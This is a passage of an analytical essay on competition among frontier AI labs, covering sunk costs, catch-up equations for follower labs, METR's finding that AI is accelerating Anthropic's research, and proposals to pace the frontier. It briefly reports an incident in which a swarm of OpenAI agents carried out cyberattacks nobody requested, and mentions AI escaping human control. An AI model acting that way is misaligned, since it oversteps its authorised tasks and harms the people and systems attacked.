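A chip used to train a losing model can run another company's model, much as a plane can be moved to another route. But Pilz, Heim and Brown, three researchers on AI policy, cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so a two-year-old chip should sell for about half its original price unless new chips are scarce. Baumol's definition allows for normal depreciation, so this loss alone would not make the market less contestable.

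A trained model is much harder to resell. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. A company that finishes second has to recover the cost of its model while prices are already falling, and it has probably spent several times as much on experiments as on the final training run. Salaries add to that cost. In a 2024 study of several models, Epoch AI put research staff at 29–49% of development costs, hardware at 47–67% and energy at 2–6%.

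Sunk costs are therefore much smaller than the headline figures for data centres, but they still come to billions of dollars for a lab the size of OpenAI in 2024. By Stiglitz's reasoning, even much smaller sunk costs could keep newcomers out if they expected a price war.

### Why cheaper training does not close the gap

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two results of this trend. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can afford it. The *performance effect* is that a given sum buys better performance over time, which also helps the developers with the most money.

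In one model, a developer's performance is p = f(i), where i is the money it spends on training. The function f depends on how much computing a dollar buys and how well the available algorithms use that computing. As either improves, the same spending gives every developer higher performance.

In this invented example, the cost of training a model to a given standard falls fourfold every year, the rate Amodei guessed. Each fourfold increase in spending adds 10 points to a model's score.

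| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a score of 100 | $1.6 billion | $400 million | $100 million |
| Score of a leader that spends $1.6 billion a year | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| Score of a follower that spends $400 million a year | 90 | 100 | 110 |
| Score of a small lab that spends $100 million a year | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Score of a leader that quadruples its spending every year | 100 | 120 | 140 |

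The top row shows the access effect. By year 2, a lab with $100 million can build what only the leader could build in year 0. The next three rows show the performance effect, which raises everyone's performance by 10 points a year. The follower stays exactly one year behind the leader.

In the last row, the leader also raises its spending faster than others, which Pilz and colleagues consider a further advantage for large investors. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year. To stay within 10 points of a leader whose spending grows at that rate, a rival would have to spend $400 million in year 0, $1.6 billion in year 1 and $6.4 billion in year 2, even though matching an old level of performance gets four times cheaper every year.

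This arithmetic also gives a rough estimate of the lag. If the leader spends R times as much as the follower, efficiency improves by a factor E each year and both increase their spending by a factor G each year, then:

lag in years = log R / log(E × G)

A follower with a tenth of the leader's money would lag by 13 months if efficiency improved fourfold a year and both budgets doubled each year, roughly the rate at which the cost of the largest training run has grown since GPT-4. If distillation makes the follower's computing three times as effective, R falls from 10 to 3.3 and the lag falls to 7 months, within the six to eight months that the better measurements give for open-weight models. The inputs are too uncertain for this to confirm the explanation, but it shows that one would expect a lag of that size from a follower that has far less money and copies well, and that such a follower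 would never take the lead.

Pilz and colleagues also describe conditions in which followers catch up. If performance on a task has a ceiling, the leader stops improving when it reaches that ceiling, while others continue to close the gap. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so a larger budget can no longer improve accuracy much. Competition mathematics may now be similar. A leader can also give away its advantage by releasing its model's weights. But leading labs now publish few of their algorithms, so followers may get each efficiency improvement later than the leaders do.

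### Unequal terms for newcomers

Entry is free in Baumol's sense only if newcomers face the same costs as established firms. American export controls on advanced chips break this condition for Chinese developers, because a company that cannot legally buy the best chips is at a disadvantage however much money it has. DeepSeek trained on Nvidia's H800, a version made for the Chinese market under earlier controls. Denain and Wu note that it has the same peak speed as Nvidia's H100 but slower memory and slower connections between chips, so they assume developers get less out of it.

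If the controls doubled what a Chinese developer pays for a given amount of useful computing, that alone would put it 4 months behind an American rival with the same budget, at the growth rates used above. China's government is trying to remove this barrier by building up a domestic chip industry. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that the government's latest fund for this held $47.5 billion by late 2024.

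Costs also differ between American companies. Google designs its own AI chips, and Pilz and colleagues expect companies that design such chips to pay less for them and get them earlier than outside customers do.

A newcomer cannot assume that today's prices and quality will last until it enters the market. Korinek and Vipra found that OpenAI repeatedly released an update shortly after a rival took first place on a popular ranking. OpenAI also cut the price of GPT-4's output by 92% between March 2023 and November 2024. Hit-and-run entry works only if established firms respond slowly, but these firms respond within weeks.

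The market's growth does help newcomers. Baumol showed that when a market is growing and large projects are cheaper per unit than small ones, an established firm that expands in stages can be vulnerable to a newcomer that builds everything at once. If a lab's need for computing grows fourfold in a year, it does not yet have three quarters of the computing it will need next year. A rich newcomer can compete for that computing on more equal terms than it could in a mature industry, and everything it buys will be new.

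### The record of entrants

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023. By August 2024, its Grok-2 ranked third among AI labs' best models on LMSYS, which ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Korinek and Vipra took those 17 months as evidence of how contestable the frontier is "for someone willing to spend the requisite amounts".

The ranking they used, from November 2024, put four labs close together. OpenAI's best model had 1,340 points, Google's 1,303, xAI's 1,290 and Anthropic's 1,286. OpenAI's 50-point lead over xAI means that people would prefer its model's answer about 57% of the time, and xAI was practically level with Anthropic. But asking people which short answer they prefer is a weaker test than the long tasks that testers now use to compare models.

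Two years later, three of those four labs make up the usual list of frontier labs. The fourth, xAI, which now belongs to Musk's rocket company SpaceX, has dropped off it.

| Developer | Main backing | November 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, with close to $14 billion by 2024 | first | second in November |
| Google | its own revenue and chips | second | out of the top three for a time, third in November |
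| xAI | Elon Musk | third | within 10 points of the leader in July, outside the top three in November |
| Anthropic | Alphabet, Amazon and others | fourth | first in November |
| Meta | its own advertising revenue | in the top ten | within 10 points of the leader in July, outside the top three in November |
| Moonshot | Alibaba, Tencent | outside the top four | 3 points behind in July, 18 behind in December on a harder index |
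| Mistral | Microsoft, Nvidia and others | outside the top four | outside the top three in November |

OpenAI has held its position the longest. Korinek and Vipra describe it as the leader in language models from 2018, and it still had a clear lead with GPT-4 in September 2023. Anthropic first topped the LMSYS ranking in March 2024 and has been at or near the frontier at each of the dates above. Google reached the top group of language models only in 2024 and has already fallen behind and caught up once. Of the companies founded since 2020, two have reached a frontier position and one still has it.

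Meta had more money than Anthropic and more chips than most labs, but has come close to the frontier only occasionally, with Llama in 2024 and Muse Spark in 2026. This suggests that money is necessary but not sufficient. The Chinese labs, by contrast, have matched one level of capability after another on far smaller budgets, with DeepSeek spending the least, but they have not stayed at the top.

Other companies gave up. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, and paid Inflection $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.AI. These deals let investors recover some of their money, which makes entry less risky. They also move the newcomer's staff to a larger company, so an attempt at entry can end with fewer independent developers.

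So far, entrants have been much better at matching the frontier than at staying there. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that people preferred to the original GPT-4, which was then 20 months old, but only four labs were in the leading group. This record covers only a few companies over a few years, and a company that has dropped out of the leading group could return, as Google did.

### What economists expect

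Between January 2024 and April 2026, the OECD's count of language model developers rose from 9 to 47, and the number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453. The OECD also tracks the best performance available at each price, which it calls the AI Economic Frontier. It found that the number of developers on this frontier rose from 2 to 8 in three years, and a place there typically lasts only a few months.

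This is good evidence that customers have more choice, but the OECD's frontier differs from the one discussed here. A cheap model can be on the OECD's frontier without being among the most capable, as long as no better model costs the same or less. That frontier could therefore include eight developers even if only three had models at the highest level of capability. Rapid turnover may also mean only that a slightly better or cheaper model has come out, sometimes from the same company.

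The OECD warns that competition could weaken. It describes the model market as highly oligopolistic and expects the risks from concentration in chips, data and skills to grow. In 2023, Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the type of chip most developers use for AI, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market. The OECD adds that companies with the best models may give only selected customers access to them, and that models that help improve their successors could make an early lead permanent.

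Korinek and Vipra found fierce competition in 2024, with prices so low that many observers thought the leading labs could barely cover the cost of running their models. They still saw a tendency towards fewer firms, because a model is expensive to make, cheap to run and useful in many industries. If their description was right, fierce competition among existing labs can add to this tendency by discouraging new ones, since Stiglitz's newcomer fears prices close to running costs.

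Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, expect a highly concentrated market for a different reason. They doubt that patents or secrecy will keep rivals out for long, so they accept much of the case for fast catch-up. But they think newcomers will lack control of the assets needed to use the knowledge, including computing, private data, and feedback from many users. They expect most newcomers to build applications on a few companies' models. They suggest that a large company might prevent this by giving its models away to weaken its rivals, and they had Meta in mind.

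Anthropic's rise supports this view more than it might seem to. The company was founded in 2021 and reached the frontier with investment from Alphabet and Amazon, two of the largest owners of data centres, and it now owes Google, a direct competitor, for computing. How many newcomers can follow the same route depends partly on how many companies of that size want to back one.

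## What makes the lag grow or shrink

A follower's lag behind the leader depends on more than its budget. Two followers with equal budgets will have different lags if one learns more from the leader, and both will fall further behind if the leader speeds up. A short equation from growth economics separates these causes.

### A simple catch-up equation

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, observed that educated farmers took up new techniques sooner than others. They assumed that the best known technology improves at a steady rate, and that the technology people actually use improves in proportion to how far it is behind the best. Someone far behind improves quickly because there is a lot to adopt, then slows down as the gap closes. The gap therefore settles at the size where both technologies improve at the same rate. It is larger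 if the best technology improves faster and smaller if the people adopting it are better educated, and it disappears only if the best technology stops improving.

In that theory the follower only adopts. Later economists added innovation of the follower's own, which AI developers clearly have. A version for two labs needs three numbers:

- g is the number of points the leader gains each month.
- h is the number of points the follower gains each month through its own progress.
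- d is the share of the current gap that the follower makes up each month by learning from the leader.

Each month the gap changes by g − h − d × gap. It stops changing when the follower gains as much as the leader, which gives:

gap = (g − h) / d

lag in months = gap / g = (1 − h/g) / d

Suppose g is 2, h is 1.2 and d is 0.1. A follower 8 points behind gains 1.2 points a month by itself and 0.8 by learning from the leader. That adds up to 2 points a month, the same as the leader, so the gap stays at 8 points and the lag at four months. The table changes one thing at a time and shows where the gap and the lag end up.

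| Case | g | h | d | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 8 | 4 |
| The leader doubles its pace | 4 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 28 | 7 |
| The follower learns half as much | 2 | 1.2 | 0.05 | 16 | 8 |
| The leader's pace and the follower's own progress both double | 4 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 16 | 4 |

The values of h and d are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real follower, but two consequences of the equation hold for any values. First, the lag depends on the leader's speed only relative to the follower's own progress, so if both double, the lag stays the same even though the gap doubles. Second, the lag cannot exceed 1/d, which is ten months here, however fast the leader goes, because a bigger gap gives the follower more to learn. The lag could be longer only if d were lower, meaning that the follower learned less from a gap of the same size.

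### The leader's pace

The best evidence on g comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the labs, although they give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic let METR look at its internal data, and METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

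Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the company's use of AI. Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

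Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Overall, METR judged that the pace had roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The result covers well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are now close to the top of many of the benchmarks.

METR also guessed that AI's help with research caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's figures also suggest that AI is speeding up research. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most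 important parts of training without human help.

#### Other explanations for the speed-up

Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public evidence also fits other explanations.

One explanation is that Anthropic's Mythos models were a single large jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one, fits the data quite well. Todd had earlier suggested, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Mythos might be about five times larger than its predecessors, since it cost about five times as much to use. A much larger model brings gains forward, but a company can't keep growing its models at that rate. However, the scores for unreleased models are evidence against a jump being the whole explanation.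 Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that when METR added the most recent ones, the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Another explanation is that Anthropic may have started large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running page of comments, notes in an entry on METR's findings that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's doubled about a year later. If AI-driven research had caused a second doubling across the industry, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, yet each company has sped up only once.

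These explanations have different implications for followers. If reasoning training caused the speed-up, it has already spread from one lab to another and will probably reach more. If a large model caused it, the leader should slow down again. Only METR's preferred explanation makes the leader's speed-up depend on already having the best model. METR's view deserves more weight because it saw far more of the evidence than its critics did, but the published scores are not enough to show which explanation is right.

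### How much followers can learn

Rivals learn most from a model they can use. If the leader keeps a model to itself, or offers it to only a few customers as Anthropic does with Mythos, rivals cannot train on the model's answers or test it to see what has improved.

If the leader holds back every model for three months, the follower can learn only from what the leader had three months ago. Under the equation, the follower then settles four months behind the public models and seven months behind the leader's real level. The real gap is 14 points, but anyone comparing released models would still measure a gap of 8 points, or four months.

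How far the leaders' private models are ahead is uncertain. Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, stresses that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than anything the public can use. But on dprkay's reading of METR's graph, two of Anthropic's unreleased models were only 1.6 to 1.7 points away from public models of the same date. That is about three weeks of progress at the current trend of 29 points a year, compared with the wait of almost four months that Cloutier and colleagues estimated for Mythos. (The same trend comes to about 2.4 points a month, so a g of 2 is roughly the right size.)

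Leaders also reduce d by hiding their models' reasoning and blocking distillation. 祁 argues that a stronger Claude or GPT used to be a stronger teacher for everyone else, so American progress partly helped Chinese developers keep up. The more leaders hide, the less a widening gap helps followers catch up.

Secrecy about research has a similar effect. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the hidden material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which could save a rival from spending months on the wrong problem. The published conclusion may still help rivals by showing that using AI to speed up research seems to work, much as o1-preview showed that reasoning training did.

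#### Why some skills spread faster

The value of d probably differs between tasks. *The Task Frontier Race* (2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes how long a task is from how forgiving it is, meaning how easily one can notice a mistake and try again. If a model gets each step right with probability p and may retry each step k times, its chance of completing n steps is:

[1 − (1 − p)^(1 + k)]^n

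If a leader gets 95% of steps right and a follower gets 90%, the leader completes a 20-step task 36% of the time without retries, and the follower 12%. With two retries a step, both succeed at least 98% of the time, so the follower's lower accuracy hardly matters even though it hasn't improved.

Programming is forgiving in this sense, because tests reveal many errors and a programmer can undo a change. Forgiving tasks also produce good training material, since the record includes both the mistakes and their fixes. The theory therefore predicts that low-cost followers will catch up fastest on long but forgiving work, and slowest where a single mistake does serious damage or is hard to see. The short lags in coding fit this prediction.

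### What followers can do for themselves

A follower's own progress depends first on computing power, and the leading Chinese companies have far less of it than Anthropic. 祁 expects the shortage to matter more as reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of training, even for companies that found a cheaper way to do the initial training. American controls now also restrict the use of chips in other countries.

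Skilled staff raise both h and d. The better-educated farmers in Nelson and Phelps could tell promising ideas from poor ones, while less-educated farmers sensibly waited until a neighbour had succeeded. An AI lab with experienced researchers can likewise act on a rival's hint before the details are public. DeepSeek had such a team when OpenAI announced o1-preview.

Followers can use AI in their research too. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese developers are trying to close the gap in self-improving AI. They can build on open-weight models, and Anthropic says that Alibaba's staff used Claude for this purpose. If AI helps a follower's research as much as the leader's, g and h rise together and the lag does not change.

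In practice the follower will probably get less help than the leader, because it has to use the leader's public models or its own weaker ones, and it has less computing power to run them. If h rises by half while g doubles, the lag grows from 4 months to 5.5, halfway between the lag when only the leader speeds up and the lag when both do.

### Whether leads will compound

*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. If the effect is strong, the lab with the best model also has the best AI help with its research, so its lead grows. 祁 thinks this could matter more than any difference in today's scores, because the leading labs are sharing less of their progress and using more of it themselves.

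Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must already be helping if it has doubled Anthropic's pace:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. Compute has not been growing any faster, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of research is proportional to √(work × compute). With the same compute, going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work.
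3. Researchers find the easy ideas first. After several months at the higher speed, the remaining ideas are harder, so the multiple is now perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve. Cotra doubts that hiring any number of people could have made the company this much faster, so a rival with plenty of money but weaker models could not simply buy the same advantage.

Adding this feedback to the catch-up equation shows when a lead feeds on itself. Suppose that each extra point of capability adds r points a month to a lab's own progress. The leader then gains an additional r × gap on the follower every month, while the follower recovers d × gap. At the starting point above, the leader's own progress exceeds the follower's by 0.8 for other reasons, so:

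gap = 0.8 / (d − r)

With d at 0.1, the gap settles at 8 points if r is 0 and 16 points if r is 0.05. If r is 0.1 or more, the feedback is at least as strong as the follower's learning, and the gap keeps growing. If the leaders' secrecy cuts d to 0.05, an r of 0.05 is enough to keep the gap growing. The gap can grow without the lag getting longer, because the leader is speeding up too.

#### Reasons to doubt it

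Research has diminishing returns. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, notes that the easiest ideas come first and that every later experiment draws on the same limited computing power. Cotra's third step also implies diminishing returns, since AI's help must keep increasing just to hold progress at its new speed.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the feedback loop into three links: better models must supply more research work, that work must speed up research as a whole, and faster research must produce better models. Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, but the second could still fail if researchers run short of computing power for experiments, or if some improvements appear only in larger models. He concludes that things "could go either way". Even if progress does not keep accelerating, he expects it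 to become two to three times faster once AI can do all the research.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is the most direct evidence against the sceptics, though Anthropic redacted the details. Before METR's report, Denain of Epoch AI had been less impressed by what the labs had published. In Lambert's *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (2026), he singled out OpenAI's figure that its researchers' spending on its coding tool was doubling every month. He thought this suggested that they find the tool valuable, but he didn't consider it strong evidence of a self-sustaining acceleration within six months.

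Ideas also leak when researchers change employers and take what they know with them. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, for example. Such leaks keep d above zero even if a lab publishes nothing. Stealing a model's weights would close the gap all at once, but the gap would reopen if nothing else changed. At the starting point in the table, a follower that stole the leader's best model would be 3.6 points behind again after six months and 5.6 after a year. If the leader were moving twice as fast, the follower would be 12.6 points behind after six months. To stay level, the follower would have to steal each new generation or use the stolen model to speed up its own research.

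### The lag in 2027

People in this debate have mostly forecast AI progress rather than the lag, but the equation can convert their views into estimates of the lag. Setting d at 0.057, with g and h as before, gives a starting lag of seven months, which is within the measured range of about six to eight months for open-weight models. The next table shows how the lag would then develop after each change.

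| Change | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader's pace doubles | 6.1 | 7.8 | 10.0 | 12 |
| The follower learns half as much | 8.1 | 9.0 | 10.5 | 14 |
| The leader's pace doubles and the follower learns half as much | 7.6 | 9.6 | 13.9 | 25 |
| The leader's pace and the follower's own progress both double | 4.5 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 7 |

When the leader speeds up, the lag at first gets shorter, because the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached at its old, slower pace and the wider gap gives it more to learn from. A fairly steady lag during 2026 is therefore consistent with the leader having doubled its pace in October 2025. The reports of a narrowing gap that China Daily and others published in the autumn are also consistent with that, though the percentages they used have separate problems.

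October 2027 will be 24 months after the change METR found. If AI-driven research gives leaders a lasting advantage, the lag should be at least ten months by then, or about fourteen if secrecy has also halved what followers learn. If followers speed up just as much as leaders, it should be about six months. If Anthropic's gain was a single jump, the lag should drift back towards seven months. A smaller acceleration would change the lag less. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, the lag would eventually settle at ten months instead of twelve.

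These numbers are calculated as if the frontier were one company, although OpenAI and Google are close to Anthropic and followers learn from all three. 祁, who expects the Americans' advantage to grow, accepts that there isn't yet enough evidence of a lasting difference in speed. The followers' monthly gains should show a change in speed earlier than the lag does. Those gains jump at once from 2 points to 3.2 if the followers' own progress has doubled, but take about a year to reach 3 if only the leader has sped up.

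Rivals could eventually match each of the leader's models even with a lag of fourteen months. But they would find it much harder to hold a frontier position, because at the leader's doubled pace they would be 56 points behind instead of 14.

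## What happens when a leading lab slows down or withdraws

If rivals can easily catch up with the frontier, a leading lab that slows down should soon lose its place. Several events in 2026 bear on this. The leading labs argued publicly about how far they could slow down, Anthropic began to delay some of its own work, and in June a US government order took Anthropic's newest models off the market for nearly three weeks.

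### Proposals to slow down together

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that ever becomes necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each loses by cooperating alone. American labs and policymakers also feared that China would take the lead if only the United States slowed down.

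In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei set out a plan for slowing down and gave two reasons for it. Progress had become much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. And in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, not to stop training them. He thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

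| Step in Amodei's plan | What it involves | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside testers such as METR get lasting access to a lab, much like an employee's | Anthropic committed to this alone |
| Democratic coordination | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Labs in democratic countries, with government support |
| Global coordination | Agreements with authoritarian governments, and ways to check compliance | Governments |

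The second step needs government support partly because of competition law. According to Lawfare, a lab that pauses on its own runs little legal risk, because the key element of an antitrust case is an agreement between companies. Schemes that commit labs to act together are riskier. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose one in which a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would pause and notify the others, which would then pause work on similar models. Pausing alone therefore carries less legal risk, but is easier for rivals to exploit.

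According to Bauschard (2026) in *The Race to What?*, Amodei also argued that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects, because otherwise those projects could pull ahead. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but objects that a "lead" in AI is too vague to set such a limit. One country could have the better model while the other has better robots and more factories using AI, and a small advantage in general capability might not let either side do anything new to the other.

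### What Anthropic will do alone

On 30 November, Amodei followed up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for a law on frontier AI and describes what Anthropic is already doing. Parekh lists the company's voluntary steps, which Amodei calls experiments rather than permanent commitments. The table compares them with Amodei's proposals for all frontier labs.

| | Anthropic alone | Proposed law for every frontier lab |
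|---|---|---|
| Using a new frontier model to improve the next one | 14-day wait | 60–90 days at first, which a regulator could extend |
| Training | Next model's initial training put off by at least six weeks, from November to January | No training past certain capability levels without matching gains in safety and security |
| Release | No general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's safeguards against misuse improve | Government power to block unsafe releases |

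Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of dozens who had already moved. According to Parekh, Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay, because the leading American labs are usually within a few months of each other and rarely lead China by more than six to twelve months.

The release schedule helps explain why the voluntary wait is so much shorter than the one he wants in law. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released a new model about every 51 days. If each one advanced the frontier, a lab with a 14-day wait would do its capability research with the previous model about a quarter of the time. A 60-day wait is longer than the interval between releases, so the lab would always do its research with a model at least one release behind. If AI now accounts for much of the speed of that research, a rival without a wait would gain a lasting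 advantage.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much these measures would delay AI progress. A 60–90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks, if Anthropic maintained it throughout. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research would continue. These are medians from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the two-to-three-day estimate is slightly too low. The estimates suggest that a lab can postpone a training run by weeks while slowing its underlying progress much less.

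Critics consider this far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before AI escapes human control, so delaying each by 14 days would gain 84 days. Häggström thinks Anthropic should accept any delay unconditionally, and should stop altogether, whatever its rivals do. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research now and try to negotiate a deal, then resume as slowly as it safely can if China refuses.

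Amodei rejects stopping as infeasible and undesirable, because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and believes that powerful AI can be safe. He also argues for staying near the front because of what he calls the race to the top, in which a lab's good practices attract staff and customers and so push rivals to copy them. He acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that the race to the top works best for the leading company, though it works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a reason for Anthropic not to race for first place, since it could set the same example from second. If so, Anthropic would lose less influence by giving up the lead than by leaving the frontier altogether.

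### The nine-to-one argument

A lead of a few months leaves little room to slow down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the months are the wrong thing to count, because the main American advantage over China is in computing power. Parrack works at the research organisation Forethought and defines pacing as running AI research below its maximum speed while continuing to offer AI to customers. The argument goes as follows:

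1. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China.
2. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart.
3. Research does not speed up in proportion to computing power, because some work has to happen in sequence. With equally capable models, 3.5 times the computing might make research 1.9 times as fast.
4. An American lab could therefore spend part of its computing power on safety and security and still keep up with a Chinese lab, or even extend its lead.

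The figure of 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5. If research speed follows the square root of computing power, and the Chinese lab uses everything it has for research, the American lab has these options:

| Share of its computing used for capability research | Computing compared with the Chinese lab | Research speed compared with the Chinese lab |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
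| 57% | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 29% | equal | equal |

The middle row matches Parrack's suggestion that American research could run on twice China's computing power, with the remainder going to safety and security.

On this view, a lab that lets its lead shrink can rebuild it. A lab that started level with a Chinese lab and worked 1.9 times as fast would regain a six-month lead in about seven months, if the Chinese lab copied nothing from it. The earlier formula for followers with smaller budgets supports this view, since it gives a lag of about seven months from a 3.5-fold difference in spending alone. Computing power would then be the main source of the lead in months, and a temporary slowdown would not destroy it.

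Parrack adds that slowing down might delay a lab less than it seems to. Parrack says OpenAI has already lost weeks to months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, so a steadier pace that avoided such setbacks might be no slower overall. Slowing down would also give labs time to protect their models from theft, since a lead is of little use if China can close most of it overnight by stealing a model's weights.

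Computing power also determines how much AI a country can use once it has a good model. With nine units of computing for every one in China, the United States could match a Chinese research effort that used half of China's computing and have 8.5 units left to China's 0.5, or 17 times as much. If three American labs each matched the Chinese effort separately, the ratio would be 15.

#### Three ways it could fail

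Parrack thinks that if China pooled its computing power while American labs remained separate, each American frontier lab could match a Chinese project that used half of China's computing power, with only a small fraction of its own. Whether that is right depends on how China's computing power is divided today. An American lab with 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart has more than half of China's total only if the counterpart has more than a seventh of that total. The counterpart's share must be well above a seventh for the American lab to need only a small fraction of its own computing power.

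Another danger is that export controls fail during the slowdown. If the ratio between labs fell from 3.5 to 2, the American lab's advantage in research speed would fall from 1.9 to 1.4, even if it kept working at full speed. This is why Amodei wants to keep the controls while slowing down. Disagreement over the present ratio affects the argument less. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts the American advantage at roughly seven to one and the lead at six to nine months. Reducing the ratio between labs in proportion gives 2.7, which would make American research about 1.6 times as fast as China's.

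The remaining objection is that the United States might accidentally slow down too much and fall behind. The figure of 1.9 assumes that both sides have equally capable models. If China had better models and they helped with its research, the American advantage would be smaller just when American labs needed it to catch up. The plan is therefore safer if the labs keep some of their lead and measure Chinese progress closely. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, believes that people who expect a slowdown to hand China victory misjudge China's capabilities.

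All of this assumes that American labs slow down together. Anthropic has no such reserve against its closest rivals. Epoch AI found that OpenAI spent more than Anthropic on computing in 2025, and Google makes its own chips. If Anthropic alone slowed down, it could lose first place within months, even if Chinese labs came no closer to the frontier.

### What the lag would be if leaders slowed

Even with a perfect measurement of today's lag, a government would not know how long a slowdown it could risk. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that it should ask what the gap would be if the American labs did slow down. They separate the capability that Chinese models owe to China's own computing power, talent and data from the capability that comes from the United States. The American part arrives through smuggled chips, distillation,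 purchased training environments, espionage, returning staff and the use of American models in research.

An invented example, using the previous section's arithmetic, shows how much this division matters. Two followers are each 14 points, or seven months, behind a leader that gains 2 points a month. Both also gain 2 points a month, but the first gets 1.8 of them by its own efforts and the second only 0.8. The leader then halves its pace to 1 point a month. The first follower overtakes it after about sixteen months. The second gets within about 2 points and stays there, because the closer it comes, the less it has left to learn from the leader.

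Nobody has measured that division for a real Chinese lab, but governments and companies can change it. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it plausibly contributes a lot and is relatively easy to restrict. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an American slowdown to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal.

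This helps much less when only one lab slows down. If Anthropic held back and OpenAI and Google did not, followers could learn from those two instead. In the example, the second follower would have little reason to slow down.

### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

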